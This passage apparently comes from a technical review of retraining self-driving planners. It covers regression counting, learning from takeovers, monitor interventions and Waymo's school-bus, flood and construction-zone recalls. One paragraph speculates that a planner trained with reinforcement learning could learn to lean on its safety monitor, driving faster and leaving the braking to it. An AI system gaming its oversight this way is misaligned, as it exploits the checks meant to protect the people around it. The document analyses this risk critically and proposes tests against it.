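Comparing each version with the one just before it can be even more misleading. After each of the 84 updates in Diffusion Planner's 12 core runs, the open-loop error on the group just used for training was higher than the deployed checkpoint's. Yet 38 of those updates reduced the error relative to the previous version. Many of these apparent gains only repaired damage from earlier updates.

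None of the updates included the high-speed group, so replay had no stored samples to protect that kind of driving. In the main run with replay, Diffusion Planner's open-loop error rose by an average of only 0.3 metres from its best level on the groups it had trained on, but it rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres on high-speed scenes. The planner still passed all eight high-speed simulations, so the practical harm was limited.

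### Scenarios that go from pass to fail

Averages can also hide changes in individual situations. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used the term "negative flip" for an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. They reduced the number of flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, especially on images the old one got right. The equivalent in driving is a scenario that the old planner passes and the new one fails, and developers can count these regressions.

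PlanTF's backward transfer covers 576 simulations, 48 in each of its 12 runs, all from groups learned before the last one. Between learning each group and the end of training, PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117. The outcome changed in 40 per cent of the simulations, although the net change was only one pass. Compared with the deployed checkpoint, PlanTF lost 146 passes and gained 56 across all seven groups.

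A developer can judge whether an update is worse overall by comparing the number of losses with the number of gains. Full fine-tuning of PlanTF produced 19 losses and 4 gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3 per cent of the time. Replay produced 9 losses and 5 gains, which is unremarkable because a split at least that uneven would occur about 42 per cent of the time.

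Those nine regressions would still be in the release, and passengers would be exposed to them whatever their cause. The simulator gives the same result every time for the same planner and scenario, so randomness in the test did not cause them. Randomness in training may have caused some. Two PlanTF versions trained with replay on the same data in the same order, but with different seeds, disagreed on 6 of the 56 simulations. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of changed outcomes with the number that differ between seeds, which helps determine whether the new data caused the regressions.

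### Final scores, averages and task order

The intermediate versions matter if a developer releases every update. In the main run, PlanTF with adapters fell to 0.198 after the sixth group and recovered to 0.378 after the seventh. The final scores do not show whether replay was better than adapters alone, because its estimated advantage of 0.076 had a confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.186. Averaged over all seven versions, the advantage was 0.068 with an interval from 0.022 to 0.114, which is clear evidence that replay was better.

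For Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning scored 0.220 higher than adapters at the end but 0.054 lower on average over the seven versions. Its average was lower because it deteriorated early, while the adapter version maintained its performance until the stationary group. The difference in averages is of borderline significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The final score is enough to compare the methods if only the last version will be deployed, but the average and worst scores matter if all seven will be.

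The order of the groups had a much larger effect than the random seed. In forward order, replay put Diffusion Planner 0.510 ahead of adapters alone with one seed and 0.460 ahead with the other. The lead was 0.011 in the reverse order and 0.046 in the third. Replay again prevented nearly all of the stationary group's damage in the third order, but by the end, later updates had also repaired the planner trained with adapters alone.

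Li and colleagues checked 83 comparisons between training methods, across different measures, and only nine held both when the seed changed and when the order of the updates was reversed. One was that replay and projection leave Diffusion Planner with a better final closed-loop score than full fine-tuning. A developer cannot choose what the fleet will encounter next, so a retraining method that has succeeded in one sequence of updates needs testing in several others, and every comparison should include the version in service.

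## Retraining on the moments when a human or a monitor took over

Interventions can supply examples of the planner's own mistakes, which ContinualDrive's logs of human driving lacked. When a safety driver takes over (a disengagement) or a safety monitor overrides the planner, the log records a situation that the planner got into by itself, followed by an example of how to get out of it. Unlike the expert in DAgger, a safety driver corrects only the situations that prompt a takeover.

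### What takeovers leave out

Safety drivers take over when they notice a problem. If a planner follows other cars too closely and nothing happens, the driver may let it continue, and the log will contain no correction. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the planner, such as perception missing an object or simply wanting to drive.

Even when the planner is at fault, the correction may come too late to be a good example. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stopped lorry. From 45 metres away it can stop by braking at a gentle 15²/(2 × 45) = 2.5 m/s². If the driver waits to see whether the planner will brake and takes over at 20 metres, stopping requires 5.6 m/s². A planner that imitates this correction learns to brake hard at 20 metres instead of gently at 45.

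*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of moment matters when building training scenes from disengagements. The study drew on 2,843 disengagements of test vehicles in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt 200 cases in a simulator. Half involved a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and half involved a vehicle cutting in after overtaking. For each case, software searched for the first moment when a road user's behaviour was very unlike the behaviour in the planner's training data, and built varied training scenes around that moment. After training on fewer than 5 per cent of the cases, the planner passed 82 per cent of the crossings and 81 per cent of the cut-ins, compared with 55 and 58 per cent after training on plain replays of the logs. The planner hardly improved when the scenes started from the takeover itself. When they started from randomly chosen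 moments, it became too cautious and got stuck in 39 per cent of the crossings.

The software also discards a takeover as casual if no road user did anything unusual. It correctly discarded 92.5 per cent of 2,400 frames of ordinary driving used in place of casual takeovers. But this rule would also discard a takeover in which the planner ran a red light while everyone else behaved normally.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also use the last second before the takeover. The log contains no correct driving action for that second, so they use a model that states its intention in words before it outputs a path, and train it to state a warning, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". Average time to collision was 11.76 per cent higher than with the original model, but the training also included reinforcement learning in reconstructed takeovers, which may account for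 part of the gain. A rule-based program in a simulator performed the takeovers, and human drivers would be less consistent.

*TakeAD* (2025) first trains the planner to imitate an expert's takeovers, then applies preference optimisation, which makes the expert's choice more likely relative to a worse one. In principle, the second stage suits imperfect corrections, because the expert's action only has to be better than the alternative.

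### DTCCL: updating a bus planner after disengagements

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) applied retraining on takeovers to autonomous buses. Takeovers on fixed bus routes tend to happen in the same few places, such as busy merges and unprotected left turns. The starting planner, PLUTO, had learned by imitation from about a million nuPlan samples.

The software on the bus saves a case whenever 20 consecutive frames of manual driving follow 30 frames of autonomous driving. To remove casual takeovers, Yang and colleagues replayed the cases in simulation with the planner in control and kept the 756 in which the planner consistently failed. This filter can keep a red-light violation that the filter in *DRARL* would discard, but it probably discards failures that the simulator cannot reproduce.

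Training directly on so few cases risks overfitting, so the software makes altered copies of each one. For a positive copy, it shifts the bus slightly or removes road users who do not affect it, and a safety checker confirms that the bus can still drive on safely. For a negative copy, it either makes the situation dangerous, for example by inserting a slow vehicle ahead or pushing the bus towards a collision, or removes an important road user, such as the vehicle in front, which makes the scene unrealistic but not obviously more dangerous. The positive copies keep the human correction as their training target. Because the driver was responding to a different situation from the one in the negative copies, those have no valid target, and the software uses them only in the contrastive loss.

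That loss acts on the network's internal description of a scene, a list of numbers z. For an original scene, its positive copy and its negative copy, it is

L_CL = −ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ))],

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the original's z and the positive copy's, s⁻ is the same for the negative copy, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences count. With τ = 0.1, similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 give a loss of 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.3, the loss drops to 0.007. The network therefore learns to describe recoverable and dangerous scenes differently, even when they look much alike. What to do in each scene still has to come from imitation.

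The full update from planner π_t to π_{t+1} is

π_{t+1} = argmin_π [w₁ L_BC + w₂ L_CL + w₃ L_stab].

L_BC is the imitation loss on the human corrections, L_stab penalises departures from the current planner, and the weights w set the balance between them. The new planner goes onto the buses only if it passes tests on both ordinary driving and past takeovers. Otherwise the buses keep the old one and collect more data.

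Yang and colleagues tested four planners in simulation on more than 2,500 past takeovers, with scores modelled on nuPlan's. Higher is better in every column:

| Planner | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 44.56 | 94.61 | 98.64 | 42.87 | 61.28 | 41.08 |
| Imitation of the corrections | 51.53 | 94.49 | 99.16 | 60.04 | 60.88 | 44.50 |
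| Same, with positive copies | 51.23 | 94.05 | 92.22 | 60.72 | 61.00 | 37.74 |
| DTCCL | 69.66 | 96.48 | 99.02 | 85.67 | 58.70 | 75.42 |

DTCCL scores 35 per cent higher overall than direct imitation and 56 per cent higher than the original planner. The paper reports a gain of 48.6 per cent, which matches neither comparison. Training on the positive copies alone did not help, and the resulting planner left the road more often, so most of the gain seems to come from the contrastive training. In one case, the original planner drove on at a red light that perception had correctly detected, while the new one stopped.

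The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the paper does not specify whether the 756 training cases were also among the test cases. If they all were, and the planner's score on each rose from zero to the maximum, the average would rise by about 30 points, more than the 25 that Yang and colleagues measured. The comparison with direct imitation is more informative, since the planner trained that way used the same cases and gained only 7 points.

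There are also no results for ordinary driving, although the release procedure calls for that test. L_stab should limit forgetting, but this experiment cannot show whether the planner kept its older abilities.

### Acting only where the learned policy beats a baseline

In a 2023 article in Nature Machine Intelligence, Cao, Jiang and colleagues tried to stop new data from degrading a driving policy by letting the learned policy drive only where confidence that it outperforms a baseline policy is high. China Daily reported that the team tested the technology in simulation and on roads, and that vehicles at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics used it.

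Several of the same researchers set out a closely related method, UBRL, in a separate paper. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, aim for

Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) in every situation s,

where a is the action the car takes, b is the action a rule-based baseline would take, and Q is the expected total reward. If this holds, the car does at least as well as the baseline, however badly retraining has affected the learned policy.

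The true Q is unknown, so ten networks estimate it, each starting from different random weights and training on a different random part of the data. The vehicle takes the baseline's action unless the learned action meets three conditions: its average estimate is at least as high as the baseline's, a large enough share of the networks give it the higher estimate, and both actions have come up often enough in training.

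In a simulated left turn without traffic lights, the combined system outperformed the baseline at every stage of training, and its success rate rose from 67.2 to 94.8 per cent. The learned policy alone did not outperform the baseline until about 120,000 training steps. In one run, the policy selected acceleration in a situation for which it had no training data, and the combined system braked instead.

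The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. The method assumes that the ten networks will disagree where they are unreliable, but they learn from samples of the same data, so they can agree and still be wrong. The method also assumes that the reward measures what matters. In this experiment, completing the turn earned 1, while colliding and getting stuck both earned 0. Suppose that in 100 attempts the baseline completes 70, gets stuck in 28 and collides in 2, while the learned policy completes 85, gets stuck in 5 and collides in 10. The learned policy would have the higher expected reward even though it collides five times as often.

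A baseline also sets a fixed floor, and an update can be worse than the previous version without falling below it. If the baseline succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the current planner 90 per cent, an update that succeeds 80 per cent of the time still beats the baseline. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, therefore add a second condition,

ρ₋(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_current),

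where ρ is the estimated performance of the current policy and ρ₋ is a lower confidence bound on the new one's. They compute the bound from drives by the current policy, reweighted with the same kind of probability ratio that Prinster and colleagues use. For a whole drive, the weight is a product over all time steps, so it can become extreme. If the new policy is 5 per cent more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that drive counts 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 130 times. A few drives can then dominate the estimate, which makes the method better suited to small updates. The condition also concerns average performance, so an accepted update can still contain regressions.

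### Learning from a safety monitor's interventions

A monitor can supply corrections without a human. In an early example, *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) trained a small network to follow another car on a simulated motorway by controlling the accelerator and brake. Whenever the headway or time to collision became too short, a monitor set a minimum amount of braking, and the car used the stronger of the network's and the monitor's braking commands.

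The network crashed the vehicle six times in 10 hours without the monitor and not at all with it. The monitor overrode 360 control commands, for a total of 14.4 seconds. Kuutti and colleagues then added these interventions to the training data and retrained the network. In another 10 hours with the monitor on, interventions fell to 198, and the shortest headway rose from 0.78 to 1.15 seconds.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The car ahead made an emergency stop only about once an hour, so each total probably comes from a small number of incidents, and chance could explain part of the drop. A larger network trained only on the original data needed no interventions. The monitor's command was also a minimum, which may not be the best response.

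Kuutti and colleagues did not report a run of the retrained network with the monitor switched off. Such a run would help rule out that the network had learned to rely on the monitor. A planner could learn to do this if it were trained by reinforcement learning with the monitor on and a reward that penalised collisions but not interventions. Because the monitor prevents the collisions, the planner could gain by driving faster and leaving the braking to the monitor. This is conjecture, and Kuutti and colleagues' training should have the opposite effect, because it teaches the network to brake before the monitor has to. A developer could reduce the risk by penalising interventions in training and testing every update in simulation without the monitor.

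Successful retraining can reduce the supply of new training data, as the drop from 360 to 198 interventions shows. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement in the United States. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive about 35 million kilometres to collect 756 takeovers, including the casual ones that would then be discarded.

The mix of takeovers can also change as the planner improves. Suppose that, per 100,000 kilometres, the planner causes ten takeovers and drivers make one casual takeover, so that casual takeovers are 9 per cent of the data. If retraining removes nine of the ten failures and drivers' habits stay the same, casual takeovers become half of the data, and a filter that was good enough before may let through too many of them. A driverless fleet has nobody on board to take over, which is one reason Waymo has its Critic search the logs for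 poor driving.

### OPTED: corrections without waiting for a takeover

*OPTED*, from September 2026, labels every situation the planner reaches, as DAgger does, but with a trained network as the expert. This teacher learns by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator that supplies maps and the exact positions of road users, so it can practise cheaply without camera images. The camera-based planner, the student, then drives in a more realistic simulator built from real recordings. At each point it reaches, the software places the teacher in the same position and lets it drive on for a few seconds. The student trains to minimise

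Σ α_k ‖w_k − w*_k‖₁,

where w_k is the student's k-th planned position, w*_k is the teacher's, and the weights α_k emphasise the positions that the car's controller uses. The updated student drives again, reaches new situations and gets new labels.

This addresses compounding error. In the earlier lane example, the drifting car was 27 centimetres off centre after four seconds, and a safety driver might not yet have intervened. The teacher starts from that position and drives back towards the centre, which gives the student an example of recovery while the error is still small.

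On 441 test scenes, the LTFv6 planner's score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 per cent, and the VaVAM planner's rose from 3.9 to 37.1. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. When LTFv6 was instead trained to imitate human logs from the same training scenes, its open-loop error fell from 4.34 to 0.60 metres, but its driving score dropped to 12.8. For VaVAM, imitation alone raised the score to 25.2, so much of its improvement came from adapting to the new scenes and artificial images.

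After this training, LTFv6 caused collisions in 23.4 per cent of scenes, up from 10.2 per cent. *OPTED* attributes the increase to the car driving further before a scene ended, and the distance between collisions stayed about the same. Road departures nearly halved, so the training corrected steering much more clearly than it reduced collisions.

The teacher's labels are also imperfect. The teacher scored only 64.8 per cent when its own trajectories controlled the car in the same simulator. It knows the exact position of every road user, so it may brake for a pedestrian the student's cameras cannot see, and the student cannot learn a reliable rule from that example. On the data both students had originally trained on, *OPTED* measured only open-loop error, which is weak evidence about forgetting. The other traffic in the simulator replayed its recorded movements, so the student could not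 learn how people respond to its mistakes, as it could from takeovers recorded on real roads.

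## The Waymo software release that drove past stopped school buses

Retraining on takeovers can correct a planner's own mistakes, but some faults arise from how two components work together and may stay hidden until one of them changes. Waymo's driverless software release of 20 August 2025 exposed such a fault. Some robotaxis stopped for a school bus that was picking up or dropping off children, then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, was still out. Texas and other states require drivers to stay stopped until the signals are off.

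### A new prediction method and an old feature

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, explains the fault. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. According to Waymo, this had not happened before the August release.

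An unchanged feature can start to fail when the predictions it relies on change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature moves the car whenever the estimated probability of blocking a priority vehicle exceeds 50 per cent. For a school bus with its stop arm out, the old prediction method never gives more than 20 per cent, but the new one occasionally gives 60, so the feature moves the car. The feature never required the car to stay where it is while the bus's signals are on, but this didn't matter with the old method because its estimates for such a bus never reached the threshold.

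The new predictions may have been as accurate as the old ones, or more so. A stopped school bus will usually leave soon, and a better model might predict this earlier, but the car must still wait for the stop arm to fold back.

Waymo changed the priorities so that the need to avoid blocking other vehicles no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This should still work after the predictor changes, provided the car recognises the signals. Retraining the predictor to give lower probabilities would have hidden the fault until a later update raised them again.

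Waymo did not say in the filing whether the prediction change was a retraining, a new network design or a change to conventional code. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, who has worked on autonomous-vehicle safety for about 30 years, speculates that a move to end-to-end machine learning was involved. The case therefore shows that changing a predictor can expose a fault elsewhere, but not that retraining exposed this one.

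In the filing, Waymo also did not mention its onboard validation layer, which is supposed to enforce traffic laws. If the affected cars had this layer, it either lacked a suitable rule for school buses or failed to apply one.

### From the first event to the recall

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the affected release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
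| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events, identify the fault and develop a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a hotfix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
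| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It found the first event through its own monitoring, and the fix reached the last car eight weeks later.

NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the robotaxi came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

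The December recall report names Waymo's November software update as the remedy, so the recall did not bring a second fix. The update was already on the cars by 24 November, when Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it. Koopman counts the update and the recall as two failed repairs, but they were the same software.

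Waymo argued in the filing that a car passing a school bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians. That ability reduces the danger, but the bus may block the sensors' view of a child until the child steps out from behind it. A car passing at 9 metres per second (20 mph) that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 2.7 + 5.1 = 7.8 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if the child appears 5 metres ahead.

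### The dispute over the remedy

The Austin school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November, according to the district, that software updates were in place. In one case, a robotaxi passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

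These five violations are weak evidence against the remedy, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district had filmed all 19 violations by 14 November, and the hotfix did not reach the last cars until 17 November. That timing also means that Waymo's assurance of 5 November, as the district reported it, was premature.

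Later incidents are harder to explain this way. On 1 December, a robotaxi passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses in early December for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, and the total was 24 by mid-January.

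The hotfix may still have helped. Before it was complete, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, there would have been about nine in the roughly six school weeks between mid-November and mid-January, but there were five. Even if the rate had not changed, five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the Austin figures suggest an improvement but don't establish one.

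Some of the violations probably had other causes. Koopman points out that many videos show robotaxis passing a bus without visibly slowing or stopping, which does not fit the explanation in the recall report. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's bus service, also said that some cars did not stop first. A car that never recognised the bus's signals would behave this way whatever its priorities were. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. This would make sense if recognition was part of the remaining problem.

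Waymo said its November changes had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also cited a record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That record covers all kinds of driving, so it does not measure how well the cars behave around school buses.

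Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion. He compares 24 violations among about 200 robotaxis in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with a rate he puts at about 1 per 100 for human drivers. This exaggerates the gap, because robotaxis drive much more than private cars. NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week imply 1,000 miles a week per robotaxi. If a private car covers 250, the twelvefold difference shrinks to about threefold. Most of the 24 violations date from before the hotfix was complete, so they cannot refute a claim about performance afterwards.

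A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had. Without this figure and a matching one for human drivers, either side's conclusion has little basis.

The district's police also argued that people learn from a ticket. About 98 per cent of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. Assistant Chief Pickford told The Texas Tribune that, by contrast, "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since a fleet of 200 cars running the same software has many more chances to reoffend than one person. But it does show a drawback of updating by release, which is that every robotaxi keeps the same fault until Waymo has developed, tested and installed new software, whereas a ticketed driver can behave differently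 the next morning.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

An incident on 12 January 2026 involved a different failure. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from its investigation. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

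The robotaxi then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from elsewhere. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi, and there were no crashes.

Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that the car moved because it was supposedly blocking the bus. The new priorities would not have helped either, because they keep the car stopped only if the software treats the signals as active, and the assistant had just told it that they were not. A better predictor would not have prevented this, but if the software recognized the signals more reliably, it might not have needed to ask the assistant. Waymo could also require the car to stay stopped when its cameras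 detect active signals, even if the assistant says they are off, though this would sometimes leave the car stuck behind a bus with faulty lights.

### The two federal investigations

The NTSB is investigating the January incident together with similar ones in Austin. It has not determined a probable cause.

NHTSA closed its original investigation and on 6 November 2026 opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the remedy. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed, but it could lead NHTSA to demand a new or expanded recall. (NHTSA has a separate investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.)

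NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after the hotfix was completed on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency kept the total confidential. The later incidents are strong evidence that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show that the rate stayed the same. The faulty release had been broadly deployed for only about nine weeks when the hotfix was completed. If Waymo's vehicles drove four times as many miles on school days in the later period of NHTSA's count, the rate per mile could have fallen by 70 per cent and most incidents would still have come after the fix.

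Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a robotaxi that passes a stopped bus that has no camera may never be cited.

### Tests that could have caught the fault

Testing the predictor by itself would probably have missed the fault. Such a test typically compares predicted paths with the paths road users took, and school buses make up a tiny share of traffic. A more accurate predictor would pass even if it occasionally triggered the faulty feature. Testing the feature with predictions from the old software would also have missed the fault.

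A different component test could have worked without a predictor. An engineer could give the feature a school bus with active signals, vary the estimated probability of blocking the bus from 0 to 100 per cent, and require the car to stay stopped every time. This test takes little effort and would have exposed the fault before the August release. However, someone first has to think of testing a rule about priority vehicles together with a rule about school buses.

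Closed-loop simulation can find such a combination by accident, because it runs the new predictor and the old feature together. If the fault appeared in one of every 100 simulated encounters, 300 independent encounters would have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. But ContinualDrive's closed-loop tests last only 20 seconds, so they would miss a car that waits 40 seconds before driving on. nuPlan's score also has no rule about school buses, so a car that drove past a stopped one without hitting anybody could score higher for making more progress.

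Comparing the new release with the old one would have been the most direct test, since Waymo reported that the fault had not appeared before August. Engineers could run both versions on the same recorded encounters and look for pass-to-fail cases, in which the old version stays stopped and the new one drives on. Reviewers could spot these without knowing about the blocking feature. But the recordings would need to include enough school buses, and the simulated bus would need to stay stopped for as long as the new version might wait.

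The timing of the release may have made road testing less useful. Austin's school year began on 19 August, one day before the release, so any road tests in July would have encountered few school buses. Waymo did not explain in the filing how its release criteria covered school buses.

A gradual rollout after schools reopened might not have caught the fault either. Waymo linked 12 citations to it over about seven weeks of broad deployment, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, a four-week trial on 5 per cent of the fleet beforehand would have produced about 0.3 citations on average, with a 70 per cent chance of none. Waymo's own monitoring can find events that produce no citation, so its chances of catching the fault would have been better than these figures suggest, but a small trial can easily miss a fault that becomes obvious across the whole fleet.

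## Waymo robotaxis on flooded roads and in closed freeway lanes

The school-bus fault appeared after Waymo changed its prediction software. In 2026, Waymo issued recalls for a different kind of problem, in which its robotaxis drove onto flooded roads and into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. Waymo left the cause field blank in both of its spring filings, so they don't show whether a learned component or a retraining was at fault. In each case, Waymo first restricted where its cars could drive. It also updated the software for closed freeway lanes, but cars later entered closed lanes again.

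### Slowing for water without stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Quartz (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a defect that may cause the car to slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

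The car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so better detection alone would not have helped. The failure may have affected faster roads because stopping there is more dangerous, as a driver behind may not react in time. Suppose that a planner assigns a penalty of 20 to driving into deep water, 1 to stopping on a 25 mph street and 5 to stopping on a 40 mph road. It should then stop on the street if the probability of deep water is above 5 per cent, but on the faster road only if it is above 25 per cent. With an estimate of 15 per cent, the car would stop on the street and continue on the faster road. This is conjecture, but it shows how a sensible trade-off can send a car into deep water when the estimated probability is too low.

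Slowing down was a reasonable start. A car braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs 53 metres to stop from 40 mph (17.9 m/s) but only about 4 metres from 5 m/s, so a car that has slowed can get close to the water before deciding whether to enter it. It still needs a rule to stop at the edge if it cannot tell how deep the water is. Depth is hard to judge because the water hides the road surface. A map of road heights would help because standing water is level. If the road dips 40 centimetres below the water's edge, the water there is 40 centimetres deep.

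Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall over smoke in July 2026. Smoke and water pose a similar problem for a planner. A car can drive through thin haze or a shallow puddle, so treating all smoke and water as solid obstacles would leave it stranded, but ignoring all of it would be dangerous.

### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

The first freeway incidents that Waymo listed were in Phoenix. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

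On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the following day. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, a car might enter a construction zone at speed because the software could fail to recognise the zone or could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

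ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* may illustrate the second reason. The passenger, Elliot Slade, was about five minutes into a ride on Highway 101 in May when the car reached a construction zone. He said it first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up while a highway patrol car chased it and officers shouted at it to stop. The attempts to merge suggest the software was trying to steer around something, but a passenger cannot know what.

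The two reasons require different repairs. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 3 to staying behind a lorry that is merging badly, and a penalty to entering the next lane of 10 times the estimated probability that the lane is closed. If it estimates that probability at 20 per cent, the penalty for entering is 2 and the car goes in. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 50 raises the penalty to 10, so the car stays where it is. But if the software has failed to recognise the closure and estimates the probability at 2 per cent, the penalty is only 1 even with the higher multiplier, and the car still goes in. A multiplier of 500 would keep the car out in that case too, but then an estimate of even 1 per cent, perhaps because of a stray cone, would stop the car from using an open lane to avoid the lorry.

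Waymo's June update addressed both problems by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they might already be in one, which limits the harm if the first two changes fail. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 61 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only about 11 metres from 25 mph. The update also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones, and Waymo gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

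### Why an empty closed lane passes the checks

A closure shrinks the drivable area without moving a kerb. If M is the drivable area on the map and C(t) is the part closed at time t, the car should stay within

D(t) = M \ C(t),

which is everything in M that is not in C(t). A monitor that reads only the map enforces M. M may stay the same for months, while C(t) can change whenever a road crew moves its cones.

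Most of the checks described so far would accept a smooth trajectory down an empty closed lane:

| Check | What it examines | Result in an empty closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | Whether the footprint stays inside the mapped road | Passes, because the lane is still on the map |
| Collision | Overlap with other road users' predicted positions | Passes, because nobody is there |
| Following distance (RSS) | Gap to the vehicle ahead in the same lane | Passes, because there is no vehicle ahead |
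| Physical limits | Curvature, acceleration and jerk | Passes if the lane change is gentle |
| Traffic signals | Red lights and stop signs | Passes, because the freeway has neither |
| Conformal clearance certificate | Predicted distance from other road users, minus a margin | Passes, often more easily than in the open lane |
| Reachable set | Whether any possible state touches a known obstacle | Passes if the obstacle list has no entry for the closure |

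Some of these checks favour the closed lane. In a queue, the car may have two metres of clearance ahead while the closed lane beside it is empty for 200 metres, so a planner that chooses the candidate with the greatest clearance would choose the closed lane. A stricter constraint doesn't help either. PILOT's optimiser would keep every corner of the car inside M exactly, and a 30-centimetre margin at the road's edge would still leave nearly all of a 3.5-metre lane available.

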